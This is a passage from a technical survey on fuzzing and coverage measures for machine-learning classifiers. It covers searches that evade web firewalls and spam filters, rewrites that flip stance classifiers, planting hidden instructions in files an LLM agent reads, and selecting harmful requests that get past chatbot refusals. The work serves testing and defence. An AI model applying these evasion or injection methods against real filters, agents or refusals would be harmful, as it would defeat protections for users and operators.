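The comparison probably favours RAT somewhat, because Amouei and colleagues wrote their own version of ML-Driven and set several of RAT's parameters by trial and error. RAT can't find an attack that is missing from its collection. The researchers also tested the firewalls without an application behind them, so an attack that got through might not have worked.

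### Searching for several kinds of attack at once

In *DaNuoYi*, Li, Yang and Visser (2022) also trained models to stand in for the missing score. For each of six kinds of injection, they sent 20,000 generated attacks to the firewall and trained a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict the verdict. They then searched for attacks of all six kinds at once. Attacks in different languages often use the same trick, such as a condition that is always true, so they trained translation models to turn a promising attack of one kind into an attack of another.

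They ran the tool against three open-source firewalls, with 100 inputs in each of 50 generations. The table gives the median number of distinct inputs that passed in 21 runs, for one of three types of surrogate:

| Firewall and kind of attack | Grammar alone | Random selection | One kind at a time | DaNuoYi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, SQL | 405 | 808 | 1,922 | 2,309 |
| ModSecurity, HTML | 967 | 1,926 | 742 | 2,852 |
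| Lua-Resty-WAF, PHP | 2,767 | 3,911 | 2,651 | 4,005 |
| Ngx-Lua-WAF, cross-site scripting | 1,175 | 2,120 | 715 | 1,631 |
| Ngx-Lua-WAF, operating-system commands | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

"Random selection" keeps the translations and mutations but ignores the surrogate when choosing which inputs survive. "One kind at a time" keeps the surrogate but drops the translations. The search without translations often stalled early, and on HTML attacks against ModSecurity it found fewer passing inputs than the grammar alone. Translations from other kinds of attack supplied inputs that the search would not have reached, much as selecting for novelty would.

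In Li and colleagues' results on Ngx-Lua-WAF, random selection found more cross-site scripting and more HTML attacks than DaNuoYi with any of its surrogates. These are two exceptions to their claim that DaNuoYi beat random selection in every case. The surrogates were 90% to 99% accurate on generated attacks, but they may have been less accurate on the mutated attacks that the search produced, and a fitness search follows its score even where the score is wrong.

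The last row of the table shows a firewall that let everything through, so no method could do better than another. The counts are also a poor measure of the number of separate weaknesses, because two inputs that differ only in letter case count as two, and every input that passed is included whether or not it still worked as an attack.

### E-mails built from a grammar

A verdict can also guide a search through ordinary prose if the tester controls how the prose is put together. In *Fuzzing E-mail Filters with Generative Grammars and N-Gram Analysis*, Palka and McCoy (2015) built phishing e-mails from a grammar whose rules supply whole sentences for the greeting, the problem and the requested action. Each e-mail's signature lists the rules that produced it. When an e-mail reaches the inbox, the generator favours those rules in later e-mails.

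The same method would work with library notices:

```
1  notice   = greeting, news, request
2  greeting = "Hello."
3  news     = "The library opens late on Friday."
4  news     = "Your book is due on Friday."
5  request  = "Please reply to this message."
6  request  = "Please visit the front desk."
```

Suppose the filter blocks the notice with the signature 1-2-4-5 but passes 1-2-3-5 and 1-2-4-6. Rules 4 and 5 each appear in a notice that passed, so neither rule's sentence causes the block alone. Only the pair 4-5 is unique to the blocked notice. Palka and McCoy therefore recorded sequences of two, three or more rules (n-grams) as well as single rules. Their n-grams consist of rules, not words, so the tester can trace a result to the sentences they wrote.

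Palka and McCoy tested the generator on a working mail system with several thousand users, and on SpamAssassin with a Bayesian classifier trained on 795,092 samples. In each environment they ran four rounds, each with four sets of 100 e-mails. By the end, all 100 e-mails got through. They call the method very noisy and better suited to administrators than to attackers.

The slides from their talk include no comparison with a generator that ignores the verdicts, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback. People wrote every sentence in advance, so the e-mails stay readable, but the search can only find misses among e-mails the grammar can generate.

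### Staying where the errors are

Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2019), in *Grammar Based Directed Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, also used a grammar, but they used disagreement between two classifiers in place of the verdict. Their tool, OGMA, tested three commercial services that assign topics to a text. It compares two services' answers by dividing the number of topics both chose by the number at least one chose. If one service returns "pets" and "family" and the other returns "pets", "travel" and "sports", the result is 0.25. OGMA counts an error if the result is below a limit, which was set between 0.1 and 0.3.

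Each service returned at most five topics, so two answers that share one topic have a similarity of at least 1/9, or about 0.11. At a limit of 0.1, an error therefore means that the two answers shared no topics.

OGMA starts from a random sentence such as "Mary saw my dog" and replaces one word with another that the same grammar rule allows, perhaps "Mary" with "Bob". If the old sentence caused an error and the new one doesn't, OGMA returns to the old sentence and tries a different replacement. Otherwise it continues from the new sentence. This works if errors lie close together, which Udeshi and Chattopadhyay expect because a well-trained classifier treats similar sentences similarly.

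They compared OGMA with random sentences from the same grammars, and with a version that never goes back. The table shows the average share of generated sentences that counted as errors:

| Services compared | Random sentences | OGMA | OGMA without going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosette and Aylien | 71% | 90% | 58% |
| uClassify and Aylien | 73% | 88% | 51% |
| Rosette and uClassify | 44% | 68% | 38% |

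Small changes alone did worse than starting with a new random sentence each time. The gain came entirely from staying in regions with errors, so many of the error-triggering sentences OGMA finds differ by a single word, and a high error rate may reflect only a few underlying faults.

The high rates for random sentences suggest that these services often disagree about short, artificial sentences, whether or not either is wrong. OGMA's swaps aren't meant to preserve meaning, so a metamorphic relation wouldn't work with them, and OGMA has to count disagreements between services as errors.

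### Rewriting with a language model

He, Tang and Chen (2026), in *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media*, do rely on such a relation. Their tool, ContentFuzz, tests classifiers that label a post as for, against or neutral on a topic. Platforms can use these labels to decide who sees the post. A language model rewrites the post with instructions to keep its meaning, and the search ends when the label changes.

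ContentFuzz resembles WAF-A-MoLE with a different mutator. In each round it takes the stored version with the lowest confidence, prompts the language model for five rewrites, and stores those that lower the confidence further. When the classifier is itself a language model that writes out its answer, ContentFuzz computes the confidence by multiplying the probabilities that the classifier gave to each token of the answer. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 give a confidence of 0.855. Some newer commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so the method doesn't work on them as it stands.

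He and colleagues tested four classifiers on three collections of posts, counting only posts that the classifier had initially labelled correctly. The label changed for 41% to 91% of these posts. They describe a language model with a plain prompt as the most robust of the four, but it was the easiest to fool on a collection of English tweets, where 77% of its labels changed.

For one classifier on the tweets, they also compared four rules for choosing which version to rewrite next:

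| Rule | Posts whose label changed | Average rounds needed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 62.0% | 22.8 | 3 |
| At random | 64.5% | 18.3 | 3 |
| At random, favouring low confidence | 66.5% | 16.0 | 2 |
| Lowest confidence first | 67.0% | 15.3 | 2 |

Following the confidence closely adds five percentage points and saves about a third of the rounds. The differences are small partly because all four rules choose from the same kind of pool, in which every version has already lowered the confidence. None of the rules tests novelty. Half of the successful posts needed only two or three rounds. A language model can change several words at once, so it can go from "Winner, claim your prize" to "Victor, claim your award" without passing through the worse texts in between.

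To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, He and colleagues used models that predict whether one text follows from another. Across all three collections, 94% of the rewrites followed from the original and 0.6% contradicted it. For the tweets, the original followed from the rewrite in only 67% of cases, and 4.3% were contradictions. Short posts evidently lose details more easily, so a tester should check them especially carefully.

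### What counts as the same state, and what counts as luck

A novelty search needs a rule for when two states count as the same. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of rule matters. They tested an agent, a language model that can use tools such as files and e-mail, by planting hidden instructions in the files it reads. Their search method, Go-Explore, comes from reinforcement learning. It stores every new state the agent reaches, later returns to one of them, and tries further actions from there.

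They first treated two states as the same if the agent had used the same tools. But an agent that refuses a request uses no tools, so refusals of different requests all fell into the same state. By their count, 96% of the attack attempts ended up in one state, much as most texts that pass a keyword filter take the same path through it. Their more detailed definition also compares the tools' arguments and outputs and the most recent messages.

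They ran both versions for 90 seconds with each of five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and counted the alerts from a detector of suspicious behaviour:

| Random seed | Same tools | Same tools, arguments, outputs and messages |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The detailed definition looks more than twice as good only because of seed 42. Without that seed, both versions average 1.75 alerts. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the seed mattered more than the definition, and in their set-up the averages stabilized after three or four seeds. They also estimate that 70% to 90% of the alerts were false, so alerts are a weak measure.

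They nevertheless recommend the simple definition, because one run with it produced six confirmed attacks and runs with finer definitions produced none. That result comes from a single seed. The successful run also lasted 150 seconds instead of 90 and had a filter against injected instructions switched on.

The same caution applies to their tests of fitness, because both comparisons used only seed 42, which had produced the outlier. When they added bonus points for suspicious behaviour to the detailed version, the number of alerts fell from 16 to 1. When they added them to the simple version, it rose from 2 to 18, but none of the alerts was a confirmed attack. The bonuses may well have drawn the search towards whatever set off the detector, but one seed isn't enough to show that.

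Running many seeds makes averages more reliable and can also uncover different types of attack. In a separate experiment without the filter, 20 one-minute runs with different seeds found four types. With 100 runs, Bhatt and colleagues collected 54 confirmed attacks, all of the same four types.

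## Measuring coverage inside a neural classifier

A tester who runs a classifier on their own machine can read the network's intermediate values as well as its score, and can use those values instead of code coverage to decide which texts count as new.

### Why code coverage fails on learned models

In the toy filter, a listed word leads to a different block of code from an unlisted one. Suppose the developer replaces the list with weights learned from labelled messages:

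```
A  lowercase the text, split it into words at spaces, set score to 0
B  take the next word
      any word:                          go to C
      no words left, score 3 or more:    go to E
      no words left, score below 3:      go to F
C  add the learned weight of this word to score, go back to B
E  return "block"
F  return "pass"
```

Let the weights be 2.1 for "winner", 1.8 for "prize", −0.4 for "hello", −0.9 for "lunch" and 0 for any word the training data did not contain:

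| Text | Score | Edges and counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| hello lunch | −1.3 | AB 1, BC 2, CB 2, BF 1 | pass |
| hello prize | 1.4 | AB 1, BC 2, CB 2, BF 1 | pass |
| winner! prize! | 0 | AB 1, BC 2, CB 2, BF 1 | pass; a miss if it comes from a scammer |
| winner prize | 3.9 | AB 1, BC 2, CB 2, BE 1 | block |

The first three texts produce identical counts, so a fuzzer keeps only the first. Code coverage now reflects only the number of words and the verdict. With messages of up to 255 words, the corpus can grow to at most ten texts: an empty one, one for each of the eight hit-count buckets, and one with the other verdict. The version with a word list allowed up to 17.

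A neural classifier repeats this kind of sum many thousands of times. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer is a group of neurons that process the previous layer's output in parallel.

The software that does these sums contains many branches, but Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that many of them depend on matrix sizes, which follow mainly from the network's design. For a text classifier, the number of tokens can also affect those sizes, so code coverage again mostly reflects the length of the text.

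Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, measured the effect on 15 networks, three for each of five tasks. They ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each network and recorded which lines of its Python code ran and which neurons became active. All 15 networks reached 100% code coverage. The share of active neurons was far lower:

| Task | Neurons activated by ten inputs |
|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 25.7% to 33.1% |
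| Classifying photographs | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Steering a car | 2.5% to 3.9% |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 17.3% to 19.8% |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 10.0% to 28.6% |

The detectors in the last two rows are effectively filters, and a fuzzer guided by code coverage would have run out of new code to cover after ten files.

### Counting active neurons

The measure in the table is neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced as a substitute for code coverage. It counts a neuron as covered if at least one input pushes its activation above a threshold t:

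```
neuron coverage = neurons above t for at least one input / all neurons
```

The coverage formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all inputs" where the definition in the text has "for at least one". Under the printed formula, adding a test could lower coverage but never raise it.

If t is 0 and the network uses ReLU, neuron coverage resembles branch coverage because it records whether each neuron has ever output a positive number instead of zero. The comparison is looser with other settings. Pei and colleagues set t to 0.75 for the experiment in the table. When a network's layers had different ranges, they first rescaled each layer's activations so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. For example, activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 in a layer become 0, 0.375 and 1, so only the third neuron counts as covered. Doubling all three activations would give the same result.

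High coverage can be hard or easy to reach, depending on the settings. With the threshold t at 0.75, the full set of 10,000 digit images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks. Odena and Goodfellow cite other work in which 25 random digit images brought a network close to 100% coverage. A lower threshold probably explains much of the gap, though the networks may also have differed.

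A fuzzer that keeps a text only if it activates a neuron that no earlier text activated can keep at most one text per neuron. In practice it keeps far fewer. The PDF detectors had between 402 and 802 neurons, and their ordinary test files activated every one, so a fuzzer that started from those files would never keep a mutant.

*DeepXplore* itself doesn't mutate at random. It uses gradients, which give the amount by which an output would change for a small change in each input value. It starts from an image that several networks put in the same class, then adjusts the pixels step by step to raise this total:

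```
  (the other networks' scores for the original class, added up)
− λ1 × (one network's score for that class)
+ λ2 × (the activation of a neuron that no input has activated yet)
```

The first two lines reward disagreement between the networks, which serves as the oracle, and the third rewards new coverage. λ1 and λ2 set the balance. The method doesn't carry over directly to text because pixel values can change by small amounts, while a word such as "prize" can only be replaced or edited in discrete steps.

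Pei and colleagues also compared which neurons different inputs activate. In a 268-neuron digit classifier, two images of the same digit shared 74 of their roughly 84 active neurons on average, and images of two different digits shared 46. If a text filter behaves the same way, a harmful message that it misses will share most of its active neurons with harmless messages, because the network puts them in the same class. Neuron coverage would then have a milder form of edge coverage's weakness.

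### Sections of a neuron's range

Neuron coverage records only whether a neuron has crossed one line. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, record how much of its usual range it has used. They run the training data through the network, note the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, and divide the range between them into k equal sections. Their k-multisection coverage is:

```
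sections reached, added up over all neurons / (k × number of neurons)
```

If a single neuron's activations on the training data ranged from 0 to 4 and k is 4, the sections are 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Three texts that produce activations of 0.3, 0.9 and 3.2 cover two of the four sections, or 50%, because the first two activations fall into the same section. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 would have been 100% after the first text.

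A fourth text with an activation of 4.6 lies outside the range and adds nothing. Ma and colleagues count such cases separately, as neuron boundary coverage:

```
(neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons)
```

The value 4.6 covers the upper side of this neuron, so coverage is 50%. Coverage can't go higher if the neuron uses ReLU, because its activation can't fall below 0. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper side and would give 100%.

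Measured coverage depends strongly on k. On one digit network, the same 10,000 test images covered 64.5% of the sections with k at 1,000 and 37.3% with k at 10,000. The number of tests also limits coverage, since one input reaches at most one section of each neuron. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through the network ResNet-50 with k at 10,000. The photographs could cover at most half of the sections, and they covered 22.8%.

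A large k makes almost every text look new to a fuzzer. A classifier with 10,000 neurons and 1,000 sections per neuron (k = 1,000) has 10 million sections. Each text lands in up to 10,000 of them, and the fuzzer keeps the text if any of those sections is new. Early in a campaign, nearly every mutant would enter the corpus, including misspellings that don't change the verdict.

The size of the network matters as much. Another measure from *DeepGauge* counts the distinct combinations formed by the most active neuron in each layer. On a digit network with 52 neurons, 10,000 test images produced 76 combinations. On two photograph networks with about 16,000 and 94,000 neurons, 5,000 images produced 4,999. A fuzzer that stored each input with a new combination would keep very few inputs on the small network and nearly every input on the large ones.

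Boundary coverage is more selective, because ordinary inputs rarely leave the range seen in training. The 10,000 digit images covered 9.1% of the boundaries in one network. When Ma and colleagues widened every range by half a standard deviation at each end, the figure fell to 0.7%. The ranges come from the training data, which an operator who downloads a finished classifier often doesn't have. They can estimate the ranges from their own messages, but if the sample contains little spam, the ranges will be too narrow and ordinary spam will look like an extreme case.

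### How the neurons in a layer vary together

Sections treat every neuron on its own, although the neurons in a layer respond to the same text and tend to rise and fall together. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, propose a measure called NLC (neural coverage) that takes this into account and needs no threshold or number of sections. For a layer with m neurons, it is:

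```
covariance of neurons i and j = average of (activation of i − mean of i) × (activation of j − mean of j)
coverage of a layer           = sum of the absolute covariances of all pairs / m²
NLC                           = sum over all layers
```

Covariance is positive if two neurons' activations rise together and negative if one rises while the other falls. The pairs include each neuron with itself, which gives its variance, a measure of how widely its activation spreads.

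Two invented sets of four texts show how this differs from sections. Both neurons have a range of 0 to 4, in four sections:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the two neurons | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 2.5), (2.5, 0.5), (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (2.5, 2.5), (2.5, 2.5) |
| Sections covered | 50% | 50% |
| Variance of each neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance | 0 | 1 |
| NLC | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1 |

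K-multisection coverage is the same for both sets. NLC is higher for the second set, even though that set contains only two different combinations of activations.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, trace these problems to the sum. Adding up absolute covariances counts every pair of different neurons twice and discards the pattern of which neurons vary together. They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the table of covariances. For two neurons, that is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance, which gives 1 for the first set and 0 for the second. The determinant stays at 0 until there are more texts than neurons in the layer, so a layer with 768 neurons needs at least 769 texts. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the determinant takes longer to compute and does not resolve their other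 objections.

Their main objection is that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two texts give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two texts with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the four texts test at least as much as the first two. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the value only when it rises, but then the order of the tests matters. If the texts with 5 and −5 come first, the value goes from 0 to 25 and then to 62.5. If the texts with 10 and −10 come first, it goes straight to 100 and stays there. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

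Dependence on order does less harm in a fuzzer, where input shadowing makes the corpus depend on order anyway. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could help guide test generation, and a missing upper limit matters little there. For filters, a bigger concern is which inputs the rule discards. In a neuron that tracks how suspicious a message looks, obvious spam produces values at one end of the range and obviously harmless mail at the other. A borderline message falls in between and lowers the variance, so the fuzzer would tend to reject the texts most useful for finding wrong verdicts.

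NLC also adds up its layers without weighting them, and Kim and colleagues found that a single layer could dominate the total.

Yuan and colleagues tested NLC on text, using a recurrent network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They compared 17,500 real reviews with 175,000 texts made by shuffling the words of 100 reviews, and measured how much each set increased coverage beyond what the training data had reached. The real reviews raised NLC by 1,280 and the shuffled texts by 133. K-multisection coverage with 100 sections rose by 1.9 percentage points for the real reviews and 5.3 for the shuffled texts. Yuan and colleagues assume that the real reviews are more diverse. Kim and colleagues dispute that kind of assumption, since a network can process altered copies of a few inputs very differently. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about guiding a text fuzzer with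 k-multisection coverage, because random mutation produces a lot of scrambled text, which can raise that metric.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) fits these measures into one general form. The tester divides the network into units, computes a value for each unit from its activations, and adds up the values. The unit is a single neuron in *DeepXplore* and a whole layer in NLC, while other measures combine neurons from several layers. In the paper's experiments on transformers, guiding the fuzzer by single-neuron coverage only slightly increased the number of errors found.

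Computing any of these measures adds time to every run. Yuan and colleagues found that, with the published code for earlier measures, computing coverage took over 80% of testing time. Rewriting the code's loops as matrix operations, which graphics processors handle well, made the calculation over 100 times faster.

### TensorFuzz

TensorFuzz uses a measure of this kind in the same fuzzing loop as AFL and libFuzzer. Odena and Goodfellow built it for networks written in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library.

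The input chooser favours recent additions:

```
chance of picking input k = e^(time k was added − now) / sum of the same term for all stored inputs
```

If three inputs entered the corpus at times 8, 9 and 10 and the time is now 10, the terms are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and the chances of being picked are 9%, 24% and 67%. An input ten units older than the newest is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked, so the choice of time unit determines how soon the fuzzer stops picking older inputs. Odena and Goodfellow report that picking inputs uniformly at random worked acceptably but that this rule was faster.

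The mutator changes text one character at a time, deleting, inserting or replacing a random character with equal probability. It uses only characters that occur in the training data, so the mutants are always valid input for the network, whereas AFL's byte changes can produce invalid input. For images, the mutator adds random noise, and the tester can cap the total difference from the original seed. The published text mutations have no such cap, so a text can drift far from its seed.

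The oracle, which Odena and Goodfellow call the objective function, is a rule that the tester writes for the network's outputs.

To measure coverage, TensorFuzz reads a list of activations, called the activation vector, for each input. Treating every new vector as new coverage would be useless, because almost every input produces a slightly different one. TensorFuzz instead looks for the nearest stored vector and keeps the mutant only if the distance to it is greater than a limit L. With L at 1 and the vectors (0, 0) and (3, 4) already in the corpus, two mutants fare like this:

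| Mutant's vector | Distance to (0, 0) | Distance to (3, 4) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3.5) | 4.61 | 0.5 | discard |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 3.61 | keep |

Once the fuzzer has stored (0, 2), it also discards (0, 2.6), because the two vectors are only 0.6 apart. At L = 0.4 it would have kept all three.

The vector can leave out some activations. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from only the last layer, whose values the network turns into probabilities, or the layer before it. For a filter, the last layer may be too small. If it holds a single score between 0 and 1 and L is 0.1, the corpus can contain at most ten texts, because stored scores must be more than 0.1 apart. The layer before it usually has hundreds of values, which leaves room for many more texts.

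Fuzzing a neural network also differs from fuzzing ordinary code in two practical ways. Graphics processors are fastest when they handle many inputs at once, so TensorFuzz mutates and checks inputs in batches. Some networks give slightly different results for the same input, and if the coverage differs between two runs, TensorFuzz stores the input twice.

Odena and Goodfellow tested TensorFuzz on three problems, each time against a random search without coverage:

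| Problem | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid numbers in a digit classifier | found in all 10 runs | found in none of 10 runs |
| Disagreement between a classifier and its 16-bit copy | found for 70% of the images tried | no new disagreements |
| Banned words from a language model | 6 of 10 words | 1 of 10 words |

In the first experiment, they deliberately built a faulty calculation into a network that recognised digits with 98% accuracy. For rare inputs it returned "not a number", the value computers use for undefined results. No image in the standard digit collection triggered it, and neither did 100,000 random tries in each of the ten runs. A filter that blocks text scoring at or above a threshold would let through any text that scored "not a number", because the usual rules of computer arithmetic treat that comparison as false. The fault was artificial, though, so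 the experiment doesn't show how often real classifiers contain one.

The second experiment compared a 32-bit image classifier with a copy whose numbers were cut to 16 bits, a common way to make networks smaller and faster. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then searched for disagreements near individual test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.4, and found one for 70% of them. The published plot shows ten runs, so the 70% may mean seven images out of ten. An operator who shrinks a text classifier to save money could compare it with the original in the same way.

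The third experiment, the only one on text, targeted a small language model trained on Shakespeare's works to continue a text one character at a time. The fuzzer mutated the opening text, and the coverage vector was the model's internal state after reading it. The goal was to trigger two kinds of unwanted output: the same word several times in a row, and any of ten banned words. Both methods produced repeated words. For the banned words, the result of six against one comes from a single 24-hour run of each method, which is weak evidence because such searches vary a lot with the random seed.

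It's also hard to tell how much the distance rule contributed. A fuzzer that stores mutants can build up many changes, whereas a random search that always restarts from the seeds stays close to them. A third method that stored mutants at random would separate the effect of building up changes from the effect of choosing mutants by distance.

### Words and attention in a transformer

Most current text classifiers are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers. Each layer recomputes a token's list from the lists of the other tokens, using attention weights that determine how much it draws on each one. *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) adapted the sections from *DeepGauge* to this design.

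They count two kinds of values as neurons: the numbers that represent each token, and the attention weights between each pair of tokens. For BERT, a widely used transformer, with texts of up to 128 tokens, this gives:

```
word neurons:       128 positions × 768 numbers × 13 layers           = about 1.28 million
attention neurons:  128 × 128 pairs × 12 sets of weights × 12 layers  = about 2.36 million
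```

Sekhon and colleagues give the first total as about 0.1 million, which is the figure for one layer. They divide the range of every neuron into sections, or bins, and define coverage as:

```
(word bins reached + λ × attention bins reached) / (all word bins + λ × all attention bins)
```

The factor λ sets the weight of the attention part. With ten bins per neuron, BERT has about 36 million bins. Each position in the text has its own bins, so a long message can reach bins that a short one can't. The measure therefore depends partly on text length, as AFL's hit counts do.

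Most of these bins concern words that hardly affect the verdict. Sekhon and colleagues' measure, MNCover (mask neuron coverage), mainly adds two masks that exclude them. One mask marks the words that matter to the model, and the other marks the pairs of words that matter together. To learn the masks, they insert a layer just after the model turns tokens into numbers, and train only that layer. The training rewards the layer for reproducing the model's original predictions while letting through as little information as possible. MNCover then counts only the bins that belong to marked words and pairs.

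If the mask for a spam filter marks "prize" and leaves out "the", the bins of "the" no longer count, and the fuzzer stores fewer texts that differ only in filler words. However, the mask marks the words the model already relies on, while misses often depend on a spelling or phrase to which the model gives no weight. In the toy filter with learned weights, such a mask would leave out "winner!" because its weight is 0.

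MNCover can't reach 100% because its denominator still includes all bins. Sekhon and colleagues computed it for a larger transformer on the three Dynabench test sets, which people wrote to be harder for models with each round. On a scale from 0 to 1, coverage was 0.175 with the first set, 0.182 with the first two, and 0.185 with all three.

Sekhon and colleagues' main experiment removed redundant tests. CheckList, a tool that generates test sentences from templates, can produce hundreds of sentences such as "I liked the cabin crew" and "I liked this aircraft". For each kind of test, they started with 1,500 sentences, went through them in order, and dropped every sentence that didn't raise coverage. This made the test sets 64% smaller on average across BERT and a related model, RoBERTa.

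The masks contributed little to the reduction. On the sentiment tests, the sets for BERT shrank by 63.6% with the masks and 63.0% without them, and those for RoBERTa shrank by about 63% either way. The kind of test mattered far more. On BERT, sets that only swapped numbers or place names shrank by 87% to 88%, but sets with added typing errors shrank by just 10%, because nearly every misspelling produced new activations. A fuzzer that mutates characters, as TensorFuzz does, produces mostly misspellings, so with a rule like this it would keep a large share of its mutants whether or not they came closer to causing a misclassification.

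### Directions linked to safety concepts

Large language models have far more neurons than BERT, and a tester can't run all their training data through them to find each neuron's range. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count only five neuron-based measures that are feasible at this scale. They also object that most activations are unrelated to safety, so a harmless question on a new subject raises neuron coverage as easily as a dangerous one.

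Their method, RACC (representation-aware coverage criteria), measures coverage over a small number of directions inside the model instead. It tests whether a set of harmful requests covers enough ground to check a chatbot's refusals. It works in five steps:

1. The tester chooses 100 harmful requests as a calibration set, with equal numbers from each category of harm.
2. The model reads each request, and RACC records the activation vector at several layers near the middle of the network, numbers 15 to 18 of 32.
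3. RACC subtracts the average vector and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the remaining vectors differ most. It keeps the first 64.
4. For every request in the test set, RACC computes how far its vector extends along each direction. Wei and colleagues call this number a concept activation.
5. RACC turns these numbers into six coverage measures and averages each one over the layers.

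The fourth step is a short sum. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, the average is (1, 1), and the two directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). For a request with the vector (7, 6), subtracting the average gives (6, 5). Its activations are 6 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.6 on the first direction and 6 × (−0.8) + 5 × 0.6 = −1.8 on the second.

Three of the measures treat the directions one by one, and one looks at pairs. For the remaining two, RACC sorts the calibration requests into 32 clusters of similar vectors, each with a centre. These are the rules with the settings that Wei and colleagues used:

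| Measure | What a request must do to cover a unit | Units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | exceed 5.0 on a direction | 64 directions |
| Top-k feature coverage | have a direction among its two strongest | 64 directions |
| Feature intensity coverage | fall into one of ten sections of a direction's range | 640 sections |
| Pairwise concept coverage | exceed 2.5 on two directions at once | 2,016 pairs |
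| Semantic cluster coverage | lie nearest to a cluster's centre | 32 clusters |
| Cluster boundary coverage | lie nearest to a centre but more than 8.0 away from it | 32 clusters |

Under the first rule, the request in the example covers the first direction, since 7.6 is more than 5.0, but not the second. It also doesn't cover the pair.

Wei and colleagues use RACC to rank and select existing requests, not to drive a fuzzer, but its size would suit one. The six measures have 2,848 units per layer, and a fuzzer that keeps a text only when it covers a new unit can store at most one text per unit. That limit is close to the size of an ordinary AFL corpus, whereas the bins of BERT would allow millions of texts.

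Principal component analysis on harmful requests finds directions along which the requests differ, and these don't necessarily correspond to concepts. Some may separate fraud from violence, but others may reflect length or style. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, so a request with an activation of −9 doesn't count under the first rule but would if the direction were reversed. A category of harm that is missing from the 100 requests may have no direction or cluster of its own.

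RACC is designed so that rephrased duplicates and harmless requests add little coverage and requests that get past the model's refusals add a lot. It mostly behaved this way on the first three models Wei and colleagues tested. A tester could apply the same steps to a spam filter, with reported spam as the calibration set, to look for spam the filter misses. This setup is poorly suited to finding false alarms, because those are harmless texts, which RACC is designed to give little coverage. That search would need a second calibration set of legitimate messages, preferably including some that the filter has wrongly blocked.

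## Whether neuron coverage leads to more errors found

A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage keeps a text because it activates the network's neurons in a way no earlier text did. This helps find errors only if such texts are more likely than others to get a wrong verdict, either as they are or after further changes. Pei and colleagues, who introduced neuron coverage, called it a good measure of how thoroughly a set of inputs tests a network. They showed that inputs of different classes activate different neurons, and that ten inputs are enough for full code coverage. Neither result shows that a test set with higher neuron coverage contains more errors.

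### Early doubts from image models

Much of the early support for coverage came from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them. Adding them to a test set tends to raise its coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) explains the errors found by coverage-based methods differently. Coverage measures divide a network's possible behaviour into very many small regions. Adversarial examples occur throughout these regions, while natural inputs are sparse. A search designed to find adversarial examples will therefore find them almost anywhere, whether or not coverage is high. This may be true of DeepXplore, since its objective directly rewards disagreement between networks. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) raised a related doubt about whether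 coverage tracks robustness, a network's resistance to small adversarial changes.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the claim on a larger scale. They took two standard algorithms for making adversarial images and added a term that rewards evenly spread activations within a layer, which activates neurons that would otherwise stay quiet. By varying the strength of this term, the layers, the algorithm and the network, they produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images. The eight networks recognised digits or small photographs, or steered a car. The researchers then checked whether sets with higher coverage were also better in three other ways:

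| Quality of the test set | Results with a strong positive link to coverage | Results with a negative link |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising coverage pushed the images towards labels that come with higher coverage (last row). In a text filter, the same effect could tilt the search towards false alarms or misses, depending on which verdict activates more neurons.

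Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of a search, but they don't call it useless, and they stress that they found a lack of correlation, not causation. Their design may exaggerate the conflict, because an optimiser that pursues two goals at once may do worse on each. A fuzzer uses coverage only to choose which mutants to keep.

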